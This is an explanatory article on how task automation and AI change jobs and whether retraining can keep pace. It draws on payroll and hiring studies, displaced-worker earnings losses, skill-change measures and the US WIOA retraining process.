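# Reskilling workers after task automation, and whether education systems can keep pace

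## Task automation, job change and the routes to new work

Task automation is the transfer of particular tasks within a job from workers to machines or software. Earlier examples include textile machinery, industrial robots and office computers. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, automation has spread to work with text and computer code that earlier machines could not do. Some workers lose their jobs as a result, while others keep jobs whose content has changed. Both groups have to learn new skills, and governments, colleges and employers run programmes to teach them. People have long asked whether such programmes can work fast enough and for enough people, and AI has made the question more pressing.

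### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. A claims clerk at an insurance company, for example, copies details from forms into a file, checks whether the policy covers the loss, chases missing documents, works out the payment on small claims, answers calls from customers asking about their payments, and passes anything unusual to a senior colleague.

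Suppose the insurer buys software that fills in the file from emailed forms. The clerk stops typing, gets through more files, and has little to learn beyond a new screen. If the software also checks the cover and pays small claims, the job title may survive, but the clerk now spends the day on the remaining work: disputed claims, upset callers, and checking cases for software errors. This redesigned job requires knowledge of policy wording and negotiation skills that the old one hardly used. Or the insurer may decide that the remaining work fits better with its senior adjusters and close the clerks' unit, which ends the job even though several of its tasks still need a person.

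Which of these happens depends on demand for the work and the employer's choices, as well as on the software. If software takes over tasks that fill 40% of the time of an insurer's 100 claims clerks, the same number of claims needs only 60 clerks. Keeping all 100 busy would take two thirds more claims, but making claims cheaper to handle doesn't increase the number of storms or car crashes that lead to them. In translation, by contrast, customers may order much more work if the price falls. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, here the percentage change in the amount customers buy when the price changes by one per cent. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make the same point about AI in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, where they write that higher productivity can lower or raise employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic the demand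 for its output is. The insurer can also choose to shrink without layoffs. If a fifth of its clerks leave every year anyway, it can go from 100 to 60 in a little over two years by not replacing them.

A clerk whose unit closes is a displaced worker, someone who loses an established job because the work ended, not through personal fault or choice. If that clerk trains as a medical assistant, they are reskilling, which means learning the skills of a different occupation. Programmes that provide this are usually called "retraining". A clerk whose job is redesigned needs upskilling, which means learning new skills for their current job or occupation. The distinction isn't always clear, since a clerk who becomes a fraud investigator at the same firm could count as either. But it affects who pays for the training, because an employer has good reason to upskill a clerk it plans to keep and much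 less reason to reskill one it is letting go.

### What exposure scores measure

Researchers estimate which jobs automation might change by scoring occupations on their tasks. For earlier computerisation, the usual score was routine task intensity, which measures how much of an occupation consists of tasks that follow fixed rules. It is usually calculated as the logarithm of the occupation's routine task content minus the logarithms of its manual and its abstract task content, so bookkeepers score high, while lorry drivers and managers score low.

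AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not those tasks follow fixed rules. Statistics Canada's *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (2026) uses "automation" for simple, routine tasks and "AI" for technologies that can perform complex, non-routine ones. Task automation in the broad sense covers both, and a claims clerk probably has high exposure to each.

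Exposure scores start from lists of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use O\*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. They take ratings, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, of how susceptible each task is to such models, combine them into a score for each occupation, and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, researchers at France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris had a language model assess the tasks in the French public employment agency's list of occupations. The assessment took into account the expertise a task needs, whether somebody has to be physically present, and how much the task depends on dealing with people. Word-processing operators, translators and journalists were among the most exposed.

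A high exposure score does not necessarily mean that a job will be lost. Tasks that AI only speeds up can raise the score, as can tasks it takes over. The score also measures what AI could do, whether or not employers are using it. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, by the Google DeepMind policy researcher Jacobs, observes that an evaluation of tasks does not show whether employers are investing in AI or changing their hiring.

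Payroll records show that occupations exposed to AI have not necessarily lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% in the whole sample. How people use AI seems to matter more than exposure. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people most often hand tasks over to Anthropic's AI model Claude. There was no similar fall where people most often work on tasks with Claude, although the pattern for these occupations is less clear in more recent usage data.

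### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest signs of change are among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in their August 2026 revision, find that between November 2022 and June 2026 the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. This leaves the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In customer service, one of the exposed occupations, employment of older workers held fairly steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. French records show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hiring of young people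 has fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique reports that, for ages 21 to 29, it had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations by March 2026 and by 7.5% in the least exposed, or about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed group. The difference narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Fewer permanent contracts ended, too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

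Researchers have not settled how much of this AI has caused. Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Its review cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and who blame rising interest rates. It also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations. In their August revision, which came after the version that Brookings reviewed, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That estimate hardly changes when they control for exposure to interest rates, but it halves to 9 points when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. With controls for interest rates,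 education and remote work together, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The signs are weaker still in Canada. Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, which Statistics Canada released in January 2026, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of the occupation's exposure. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether the more recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States.

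For anyone planning training, the pattern matters about as much as the cause. None of these three countries yet has large numbers of workers displaced by AI, though that may change. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect. In Genre and Parpais's analysis of a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But the people losing out so far seem to be young people who were never hired, rather than displaced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be best at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and formal courses, while it complements the tacit knowledge they pick up through practice. If that is right, colleges should worry, because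 a course on its own is worth less to a beginner than it was, and the junior jobs where beginners used to get that practice are scarce.

### Four routes and the delays they share

Adults can gain new skills through four main routes. Public programmes pay for training and usually help with job search; in the United States, their main federal source is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Sector programmes train people for one industry that is hiring, and employers in that industry help design them. Colleges and vocational schools offer short and long courses that lead to qualifications different employers can recognise. Employers also provide or pay for training for their existing staff, which European statisticians call continuing vocational training.

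Workers often combine several routes to new work. Jacobs gives the hypothetical example of a man who loses his job at an Ohio car-parts plant after the owner brings in robots. After a long search for work, he goes to a public job centre, where staff test his maths, reading and aptitudes and a counsellor discusses his options with him. If he needs money soon, he may go straight to job search and on-the-job training. Otherwise, he may spend longer in a classroom at a community college or technical school before looking for work.

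Every step of retraining takes time. Before a worker can start, people have to notice that the work is changing and design a course. The worker then has to enrol, learn and find a job.

Changes in the job market can take years to detect. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not document the gap among young workers until August 2025, even with monthly payroll data of a kind that few colleges or job centres can see. A year later, they still described their results as early indicators, not proof that AI was the cause. Colleges therefore have to either wait for firm evidence and start courses late, or guess what to teach. Training providers have to predict which skills employers will want, which Jacobs thinks has always been hard, if not impossible, and is becoming harder because of AI.

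Enrolment brings further delays, such as eligibility checks and finding childcare and transport. During the course, the trainee gives up earnings and job offers. This loss, which economists call the lock-in effect, grows with the length of the course. Even after good teaching, the search for work can fail because there may not be enough skilled jobs, and many displaced workers end up in lower-paid ones.

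The first class on a new course has to wait through all these delays. Later classes don't have to wait for anyone to notice the change or design the course, so existing courses can start sooner than courses for work that is only now appearing. The routes also differ in where they lose time. An insurer that automates its own claims desk knows about the change first, can train its clerks during working hours, and has the redesigned job ready for them, but this helps only the clerks it keeps. Employers in a sector programme can tell it early what they need and may hire the trainees. A public programme often reaches workers only after they have lost their jobs, as in Jacobs's example, so they have no wage during the remaining steps.

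The technology keeps changing while workers retrain. Brookings warns that even robust conclusions about how today's language models affect work could quickly become obsolete. A syllabus could too. A clerk who spends a year learning to check the software's decisions may return to a newer version that needs much less checking.

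## What displaced workers lose and where they can move

### Measuring the loss

Suppose an insurer closes its claims unit, and a clerk who earned $40,000 finds other work at $34,000. Her loss is probably more than $6,000 a year, because her pay would have risen if the unit had stayed open, and the insurer may have cut her overtime before closing it. Economists therefore measure the earnings loss as the gap that opens between displaced workers and similar workers who kept their jobs, following both groups from several years before the layoffs to several years after.

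In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) estimated how much workers' earnings fell after they lost their jobs, using quarterly earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986. They selected people who had worked for one employer for at least six years, some of whom left between 1980 and 1986. The records don't show who resigned and who lost their job, so the main results cover firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak, where most departures were probably involuntary.

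Six years after leaving these firms, workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old earnings. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Earnings had begun to slip about three years before the workers left, so a study with only one year of data from before they left would have missed nearly half the loss. Other researchers have found losses up to 20 years after displacement, according to *Choosing a control group for displaced workers* (2016), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

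The estimated loss depends a good deal on which workers the displaced are compared with. The Pennsylvania comparison group included only people who stayed with one employer throughout, which few people can count on. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) found that this restriction can double the estimate. They dropped it and used the same method for records from seven European countries. Their displaced workers were 50 or younger, had at least three years with their employer, and left a workplace that lost at least 30% of its staff that year. They paired each one with a worker of the same sex in the same industry, with similar age, earnings and tenure.

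| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of having work after 5 years | Daily wage of those in work after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | about −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | about −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | about −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | about −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | about −5% |
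| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | about −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | about −17% |

In an earlier version of the study, *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (2022), Bertheau and colleagues report that the use of active labour market programmes predicts a significant part of these differences. These are public schemes meant to get people into work, such as training, job search assistance or wage subsidies. With only seven countries, though, almost anything that separates Scandinavia from southern Europe would also predict the differences.

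### Time without work and lower pay

For experienced American workers, most of the loss comes after they find another job. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011), in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining*, give the example of a 40-year-old who earned $48,000, spends a year out of work and then earns $12,000 a year less. Unemployment benefit replaces 47% of her pay for the first six months, or about $11,000, so the year without work costs her about $37,000. The lower pay costs her $228,000 over the next 19 years, roughly 85% of the total. Even with future earnings discounted at 4% a year, the lower pay costs her about $158,000, more than four times the cost of the year without work. If job search help let her start the new job five weeks sooner, she would gain only about $3,500.

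Displaced workers lose less pay if they had been in their jobs for a short time. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* covers people in Washington State who claimed unemployment benefit in 1991. Four years after losing their jobs, those who had held them for one and a half to three years earned about 10% less than before. The drop was 23% for those with three to six years in the job and about 30% for those with more.

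The split is different where many people never return to work. The Pennsylvania study couldn't show this because it excluded anyone who had no earnings for a whole calendar year. In Italy, as the table shows, displaced workers who had jobs five years later earned only about 7% less per day than their counterparts, but displaced workers were much less likely to have jobs. Bertheau and colleagues found that 15% to 25% of Spanish, Italian and Portuguese workers who lost their jobs in 2010 had not worked again five years later. Training programmes in these countries need to focus first on getting people hired, then on raising their pay.

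Researchers disagree about why the next job pays less. Some of a worker's skills, such as knowing the old firm's products and people, may be useful only there. A worker who had been promoted several times may have to start again in a junior position. Or the old employer may have paid better than most. Bertheau and colleagues estimated how much more or less each employer pays than others would pay the same person. They found that moving to lower-paying employers explained about 35% of the wage loss in Spain and all of it in Portugal. But in Washington State during the Great Recession, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, attributed only 25% of the fall in hourly wages to this, and pointed instead to lost skills or the loss of a good match between worker and employer. The cause matters for training because a course can replace lost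 skills but can't change how well the next employer pays compared with others.

### The part technology plays

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured how much the share of online job adverts asking for computer or software skills changed in each US occupation between 2007 and 2017, then looked at what displaced workers from each occupation earned afterwards. Among the 6,742 people covered in their online appendix (2022), earnings fell by about 3.4% more where computer requirements had risen by one standard deviation more. The effect was similar for people under and over 45, for men and women, and at different levels of education.

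It was also about the same for people who were out of work for seven weeks or less. They can hardly have fallen behind in seven weeks, so their skills had probably gone out of date while they were still employed. Someone whose firm never updates its software can keep a job for years and discover only after losing it that other firms want different skills.

The occupations with the fastest-rising computer requirements weren't shrinking, and their average pay rose faster than elsewhere. So the jobs still existed, but many displaced workers no longer qualified for them. Nearly 80% of people who switched out of the most affected occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of those who switched out of the least affected. Braxton and Taska's summary of the study attributes the larger losses to these switchers. Other differences between occupations may account for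 part of the pattern. But *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024), a preliminary draft, reports that workers in Germany lost more after a plant closure if the tasks of their occupation had changed more since they entered it.

Workers lose much less when an occupation declines slowly. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used successive editions of a US government careers guide to find occupations where employment fell by at least 25% after the mid-1980s, and to check whether technology was a likely cause. They then followed Swedes who worked in those occupations in 1985 and compared them with others of the same sex and similar age, education, income and location whose occupations did not decline. The workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total from 1986 to 2013, or about 2% less when compared only with people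 in similar occupations and industries. The lowest-paid third in each occupation lost 8% to 11%.

These losses are smaller than those in the layoff studies partly because the Swedish figures include people who never lost a job. An occupation can shrink as employers stop replacing people who retire and other workers move to new jobs without becoming unemployed. A slow decline also doesn't leave one town with many jobseekers at once, as a plant closure can. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have helped too, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, where their estimates are less precise.

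So far, AI looks more like the Swedish case than the Pennsylvanian one, because firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff. That is encouraging for people already in work. But everyone in the Swedish study already had an occupation in 1985, so the results leave out young people who could not get into a declining occupation.

### Near and far moves

How much a displaced worker loses also depends on how different the next job is. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measure the distance between two occupations by the tasks people do in them. In the simplest version, every job is a mix of analytical and manual tasks, and each occupation gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its analytical share. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their weights, and the share of skills a worker can carry over is one minus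 that distance.

In a hypothetical example with invented weights, a claims clerk has ten years' experience in a job with an analytical weight of 0.8. Payroll work has a weight of 0.7, so the distance is 0.1 and the clerk keeps 90% of those analytical skills, equivalent to nine years' experience. Warehouse picking has a weight of 0.1, so the distance is 0.7 and the clerk keeps only 30%, or three years' worth.

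Gathmann and Schönberg based their estimates on German surveys in which some 30,000 employees reported their tasks, and on the job histories of more than 100,000 workers. Bakers and cooks had very similar tasks. The farthest move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. Displaced workers who found a job in a similar occupation lost 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to a very distant one lost almost three times as much. On a wage of $48,000, that would be about $5,800 a year for the near move and up to $17,000 for the far one. The Pennsylvania results are roughly consistent with this. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost 18% to 20% of their expected earnings, and those who left manufacturing lost 38%.

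Two kinds of task are too few for career advice. Carpenters and bakers both do mostly manual work, but a carpenter can use far more of their skills in cabinet making than in baking. Even with many kinds of task, a measure based on the share of time spent on each doesn't account for how difficult the tasks are. A bookkeeper and a finance director who divide their time in the same way would have a distance of zero. The measure also gives the same distance in both directions, although the director could probably do the bookkeeper's job immediately and the bookkeeper could not do the director's.

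### What else blocks a move

Occupations that require similar skills may be shrinking too. Software that can read claims forms can probably read timesheets, so a claims clerk who moves to payroll may still be at risk, even though most of the skills carry over. The occupations that are hiring may require less familiar skills and pay beginners too little to cover a mortgage.

The available work may also be far from where displaced workers live. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was much higher, lost about $700 a quarter more in the long run than those around Philadelphia. But they estimate that average losses would have been only 30% smaller if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia. They wrote in 2011 that counsellors must sometimes be ready to tell trainees that a course will pay off only if they move to another community.

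Licensing requirements can slow a move between jobs, even when the work is similar. A paramedic already does many of a nurse's tasks, but cannot work as a nurse without the required qualification and registration. Licences also do not always carry over from one US state to another.

In the 1993 version of the Pennsylvania study, displaced workers' losses depended only slightly on age and sex. But older workers have less time to earn back the cost of retraining. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a course that costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year. With a 2% discount rate, the net gain is about $40,000 for a 30-year-old with 35 working years left, but only $15,700 for a 50-year-old with 15. The 50-year-old's earnings would have to rise by $3,900 a year to produce the same net gain as the 30-year-old's.

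Because of these obstacles, two workers with the same AI exposure can have very different prospects if they lose their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) therefore distinguishes exposed workers who have the means to adjust from those who do not.

### How much training would have to achieve

A worker whose pay falls by 25%, from $48,000 to $36,000, needs a 33% raise to recover her old pay. Economists usually estimate that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10%. If a year of retraining raises them as much, she needs about three years of it, since three 10% raises compound to 33%. After a 20% loss, two years would bring her back to about 97% of her old pay.

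Jacobson and colleagues calculate that raising a worker's pay from $25,000 back to $30,000 would take an investment of about $70,000: $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in earnings forgone during 20 months of training. Most public programmes offer far less. From one that spends $3,000 per person, they would expect a gain of only 2% or 3%. For a worker whose pay has fallen by $12,000 to $36,000, that is about $700 to $1,100 a year. Such a programme can still be worth its cost, but it leaves most of the loss in place. They think wage insurance, which tops up pay in a worse-paid job, has a better chance of offsetting the losses.

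A short course may do more for displaced workers if it helps them move to an occupation that uses similar skills instead of a very different one. In the German figures, workers who move to a similar occupation earn 88% of their old wage, while those who move to a very different one earn about 65%. That gap is worth about as much as three years of schooling. Some of it probably reflects differences between the two groups of workers, so someone steered into a more similar occupation wouldn't gain the full amount. But a claims clerk who already has most of the skills for a similar job may need only a few months to learn the rest, provided employers are hiring for that job.

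## How fast the skills required in jobs change

How long a retraining course stays useful depends on how fast the skills it teaches change. Estimates of this speed differ widely, largely because researchers measure different things.

### Three ways to measure change

Researchers can measure how fast job skills change by comparing job advertisements from different years, asking employers what they expect, or comparing successive editions of an occupational database such as O\*NET. If an insurer bought software that settles small claims, and its clerks then spent more of the day on disputed ones, each method would miss part of the change.

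The change shows up in job adverts only when the insurer next hires a clerk, so adverts miss it if the insurer trains its existing clerks and doesn't recruit. Even when it recruits, it may leave out skills it takes for granted, and an advert rarely shows how long a skill takes to learn. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) adds that online adverts cover graduate jobs better than jobs that need less education. Adverts may also miss change in licensed occupations. For example, if medical schools start teaching a new technique, hospitals don't need to ask for it because they know that younger doctors have learned it.

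A survey of managers can identify changes in required skills before they happen. But the answers are forecasts, and managers may differ in what they count as a skill or as a change in one.

O\*NET includes occupations that employers seldom advertise online, and it describes people already in a job as well as new recruits. But each entry describes an occupation as it was at the last review, so an unchanged entry may only mean that nobody has reviewed it since. One entry also has to cover every claims clerk in the country, whether or not their employer has bought the software. Lightcast calls official classifications "often too slow or too broad", which is a real risk, although the company has an interest in saying so because it sells data from job adverts.

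### What job adverts show

Deming and Noray compared about 22.7 million adverts that US employers posted online in 2007 and 2019. They had data on which skills each advert listed, nine on average, ranging from problem-solving to truck driving. For each occupation, they calculated the share of adverts that listed each skill in each year. They then added up the changes in these shares over all skills, counting rises and falls alike:

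$$\text{Skill change} = \sum_{s} \left| p_{s,2019} - p_{s,2007} \right|$$

Here $p_{s,2019}$ is the share of the occupation's adverts that listed skill $s$ in 2019. With invented figures for claims clerks and only three skills, the sum looks like this:

| Skill | Share of adverts, 2007 | Share of adverts, 2019 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Negotiation | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
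| Claims software | 0% | 35% | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | **0.95** |

The score is better for ranking occupations than for measuring how much of a job has changed. It is not the percentage of skills that employers have replaced, and it can rise well above 1 because the real calculation covers thousands of skills. Swapping one software package for another counts twice, once for the old package and once for the new one. Changes in wording can also raise the score, for example if employers start to write "collaboration" instead of "teamwork" and the data list these as two skills.

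The average score was 3.01, after an adjustment for changes in the number and length of adverts. These are some of the occupations near the top and bottom of the ranking:

| Fast-changing occupations | Score | Slow-changing occupations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 | Motor vehicle operators | 1.27 |
| Advertising, marketing and sales managers | 4.04 | Cooks and food preparation workers | 1.38 |
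| Engineers | 3.77 | Cleaners and pest control workers | 1.59 |
| Financial specialists | 3.75 | School teachers | 1.64 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.44 | Metal and plastic workers | 2.15 |

Office work changed faster than average, so a displaced clerk who moves to another office job will probably have to keep learning after retraining. Nearly all the slowest-changing skilled professional jobs were in education and healthcare. Training for these jobs may stay useful for longer, but many require a licence, so job adverts may understate how much they changed.

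Deming and Noray also counted adverts that listed at least one new skill, meaning one that was absent in 2007 or became at least 20 times more common by 2019. When they compared adverts from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, about 29% of those from 2019 listed a new skill. The share was 47% in computing and mathematics but under 20% in education, law and social services. Specific software accounted for about a third of the turnover in skills. Employers wanted Python and R, and had largely stopped asking for Adobe Flash and the page-layout program QuarkXPress. New requirements in healthcare included electronic medical records.

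Experienced workers also needed new skills. In computing and engineering, about 41% of job adverts listed a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for people with four or more years' experience. An experienced engineer who lost a job in 2019 could therefore face requirements that did not exist when they started work.

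### What employers expect

The best-known survey of employers is the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*. The Forum and its partners surveyed senior managers, mostly heads of personnel, training or strategy, between May and September 2024. The 1,043 companies that responded had more than 14 million employees in total. The Forum aimed for companies with at least 500 staff and left out small firms and informal work.

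On average, these employers expected 39% of their workers' core skills to change by 2030. They also estimated that 59 out of every 100 workers would need training by then. They planned to upskill 29 of these in their current roles and to reskill 19 for other roles in the same organisation. The other 11 were unlikely to get training. Employers based in North America put the total at 67 in 100, while those in Central Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa put it below 50.

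The estimate of 59 workers in 100 does not measure how much training each of them needs, which could be anything from an afternoon with new software to a year in a classroom. It also does not mean that 59 jobs in 100 will disappear.

The World Economic Forum's newer edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, was published on 3 December 2026 and covers more than 1,500 employers. They expect 40% of core skills to change within five years, almost the same share as in the previous edition. But they expect 64 workers in 100 to need training by 2032, five more than before. Of those 64, they expect to upskill 31, reskill 19 and leave 14 without the training they need, which is three more than before.

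According to the new edition, 44% of the roles most similar to a declining role are also expected to decline, which complicates the advice to move to a similar occupation. About six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one lead into a different job family.

All these figures are expectations. In 2016, employers predicted that 35% of skills would change over the following years. They raised their forecast to 44% in 2023 and lowered it to 39% in 2025. The World Economic Forum suggests that more training may have helped companies anticipate what they need, since the share of staff who had completed training rose from 41% in the 2023 survey to 50% in the 2025 one. That is possible, but the lower forecast doesn't show that skills were changing more slowly, and the mix of companies that answered may also have changed.

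### The half-life of a skill

Consultants often express the pace of change as a half-life, a term from physics for the time it takes for half of a radioactive substance to decay. According to the consulting firm BCG, the average half-life of skills is now under five years, and half that in some technical fields.

The Forum's 39% gives a longer half-life. If 39% of skills change in five years, 61% stay the same. Dividing 39 by five would give 7.8% a year, but this is too low, because each year's change applies only to the skills that are still left. The yearly rate $r$ has to satisfy

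$$(1-r)^5 = 0.61$$

which gives a rate of about 9.4% a year. At that rate, half the original skills remain after $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.906$, or about seven years. The 40% in the newer edition gives 6.8 years. A half-life of five years would require half of all skills to change in five years, and one of two and a half years would require three quarters to change.

Even seven years is a doubtful estimate of how long knowledge lasts, because it assumes that every skill is equally likely to change each year. Software packages are often replaced, whereas negotiation hardly changes. At a constant 9.4% a year, only 37% of a job's original skills would remain after ten years. That share could be close to 61% if most of the turnover happens among the same software skills.

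Deming and Noray's job adverts give a rough test over a longer period. In computing and mathematics, one of the fastest-changing fields, only about 16% of adverts from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. If skills had a half-life of five years, nearly all the adverts would have, because about four fifths of skills would have gone and a typical advert listed nine. The count is strict, since it leaves out very rare skills and treats a skill as obsolete only if it became at least 80% less common. Skills may also be changing faster now than they did then. Still, the gap is probably too wide for the strict definition alone to explain.

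A half-life also gives every skill the same weight. An insurer might add an AI tool to the skills listed in its job adverts. A clerk might learn that tool in a week but still need years of experience with policy wording to spot its mistakes. Old skills can also help people learn new ones. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash. Flash programmers quickly learned other technical skills, so their wages did not suffer.

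Deming and Noray describe this race between learning and obsolescence with a simple model of a worker's pay in year $t$ of a career:

$$\text{pay}_t = w\,[H + (t-1)a]\,(1-\Delta)^{t-1}$$

Here $w$ is the rate of pay in that career, $H$ is what the worker learned in college, $a$ is what they learn each year at work, and $\Delta$ is the share of tasks that are new each year. Suppose a graduate starts with 10 units of skill and learns one more each year, reaching 15 after five years. If 2% of tasks are new each year, those 15 units are worth 13.6. If 9.4% are new, they are worth only 9.2, and the graduate earns less than at the start.

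Actual careers look better than the example. Deming and Noray find that earnings grow rapidly for graduates in every field. Those in computing, engineering and business start with the largest advantage over other graduates, but lose part of it as their skills age. So either these workers learn much faster than in the example, or their knowledge loses value more slowly than lists of skills change.

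People with jobs can do much of this learning at work if their employer keeps its software up to date. That may be why the Flash programmers kept their wages, while the displaced workers in Braxton and Taska's study lost more pay where computer requirements had risen.

### Whether AI has quickened the change

Recent job adverts suggest that the skills jobs require are changing faster, although the figures come from companies that sell data or advice on the subject. According to Lightcast's *The Speed of Skill Change* (2025), 32% of the skills required for the average US job changed between 2021 and 2024. In Britain, 33% of the average job's top 20 skills changed, according to Lightcast's *The UK Skills Revolution* (2025).

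Lightcast scored each US occupation from 0 to 100 for how much its skills had changed in three years, and the 32% is the average of those scores. Treating it as the share of skills that changed gives a half-life of about 5.4 years, close to the popular claim. That reading is wrong if 100 stands for the occupation that changed most, rather than for one where every skill was replaced.

Lightcast also finds that the skills required in jobs changed almost as much in the latest three years as in the previous five, which would make the yearly pace up to two thirds faster. It names AI as the largest cause. But ChatGPT came out well into those three years, and employers were also still adjusting to the pandemic.

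More recently, the accounting and consulting firm PwC drew on more than a billion job adverts from six continents for its *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer*. It found that the skills required are changing more than twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. That gap alone doesn't show that AI is the cause, because computer occupations already scored nearly four times as high as driving jobs for skill change in Deming and Noray's figures, which end three years before ChatGPT's release.

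A widening gap would be better evidence that AI has sped up the change, and PwC reports that the gap has grown by 75% in a year. But other trends in the same occupations could also widen it. PwC has also updated the index it uses to sort jobs by exposure, so if last year's figure relied on an older version, some of the increase may come from the change of index.

Employers in the Forum's latest survey expect skills to change at about the same pace as before (40%, compared with 39% two years earlier), but they expect different skills to matter. AI literacy now ranks first among core skills, and 82% of employers expect to use it more by 2032. Employers are divided on programming, which 24% expect to use less. There is therefore stronger evidence that AI has changed which skills employers want than that it has made skills in general change faster.

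Some of the new requirements may also be harder to teach than software. PwC finds that adverts for junior jobs highly exposed to AI are seven times more likely to ask for skills such as leadership and strategic thinking than adverts for the least exposed junior jobs. Colleges can add an AI tool to a course fairly quickly, but people usually learn to lead by working with others for several years.

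## What public retraining programmes achieve on average

In the United States, a claims clerk who loses her job and wants publicly funded retraining will probably apply under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). The job centres where she would apply grew out of a national network of employment offices that Congress created in 1933. The first large federal retraining programme began under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 and, according to Jacobs, retrained 1.9 million people over the following decade. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced that programme's successors in 1998, and WIOA replaced WIA in 2015.

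### One clerk's route through WIOA

At the job centre, staff first check whether the clerk is eligible. One WIOA funding stream serves displaced workers, whom the law calls "dislocated workers". She qualifies for this stream if her employer has laid her off, she can claim unemployment benefit or has used it up, and she is unlikely to return to her old industry or occupation. A second serves adults in general and gives priority to people who receive public assistance, have low incomes or lack basic skills.

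She can then look through job listings, get help with her CV and plan a search with an adviser. Most people receive only these services. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analyses more than 23 million WIOA participation records from 2017 to 2023. About 22.7 million show no formal training, so at most about one in twenty records shows any. The records probably include many people who only wanted help with a job search. If so, the share who trained is higher among those who enrolled for more.

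To get training, the clerk has to convince a caseworker that job search help alone is unlikely to get her a job with adequate pay, that training would improve her chances, and that she can finish the course. WIA required people to try job search help first. WIOA dropped that rule, but she still has to use other grants, such as federal Pell grants for low-income students, before WIOA funds can pay for training.

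If the caseworker agrees, she gets a voucher, officially an "individual training account", which pays for a course up to a limit that the local workforce board sets. It doesn't replace her wage while she studies. She chooses from the state's list of approved courses, which have to lead to an occupation in demand. Lorry driving and nursing assistance are common choices.

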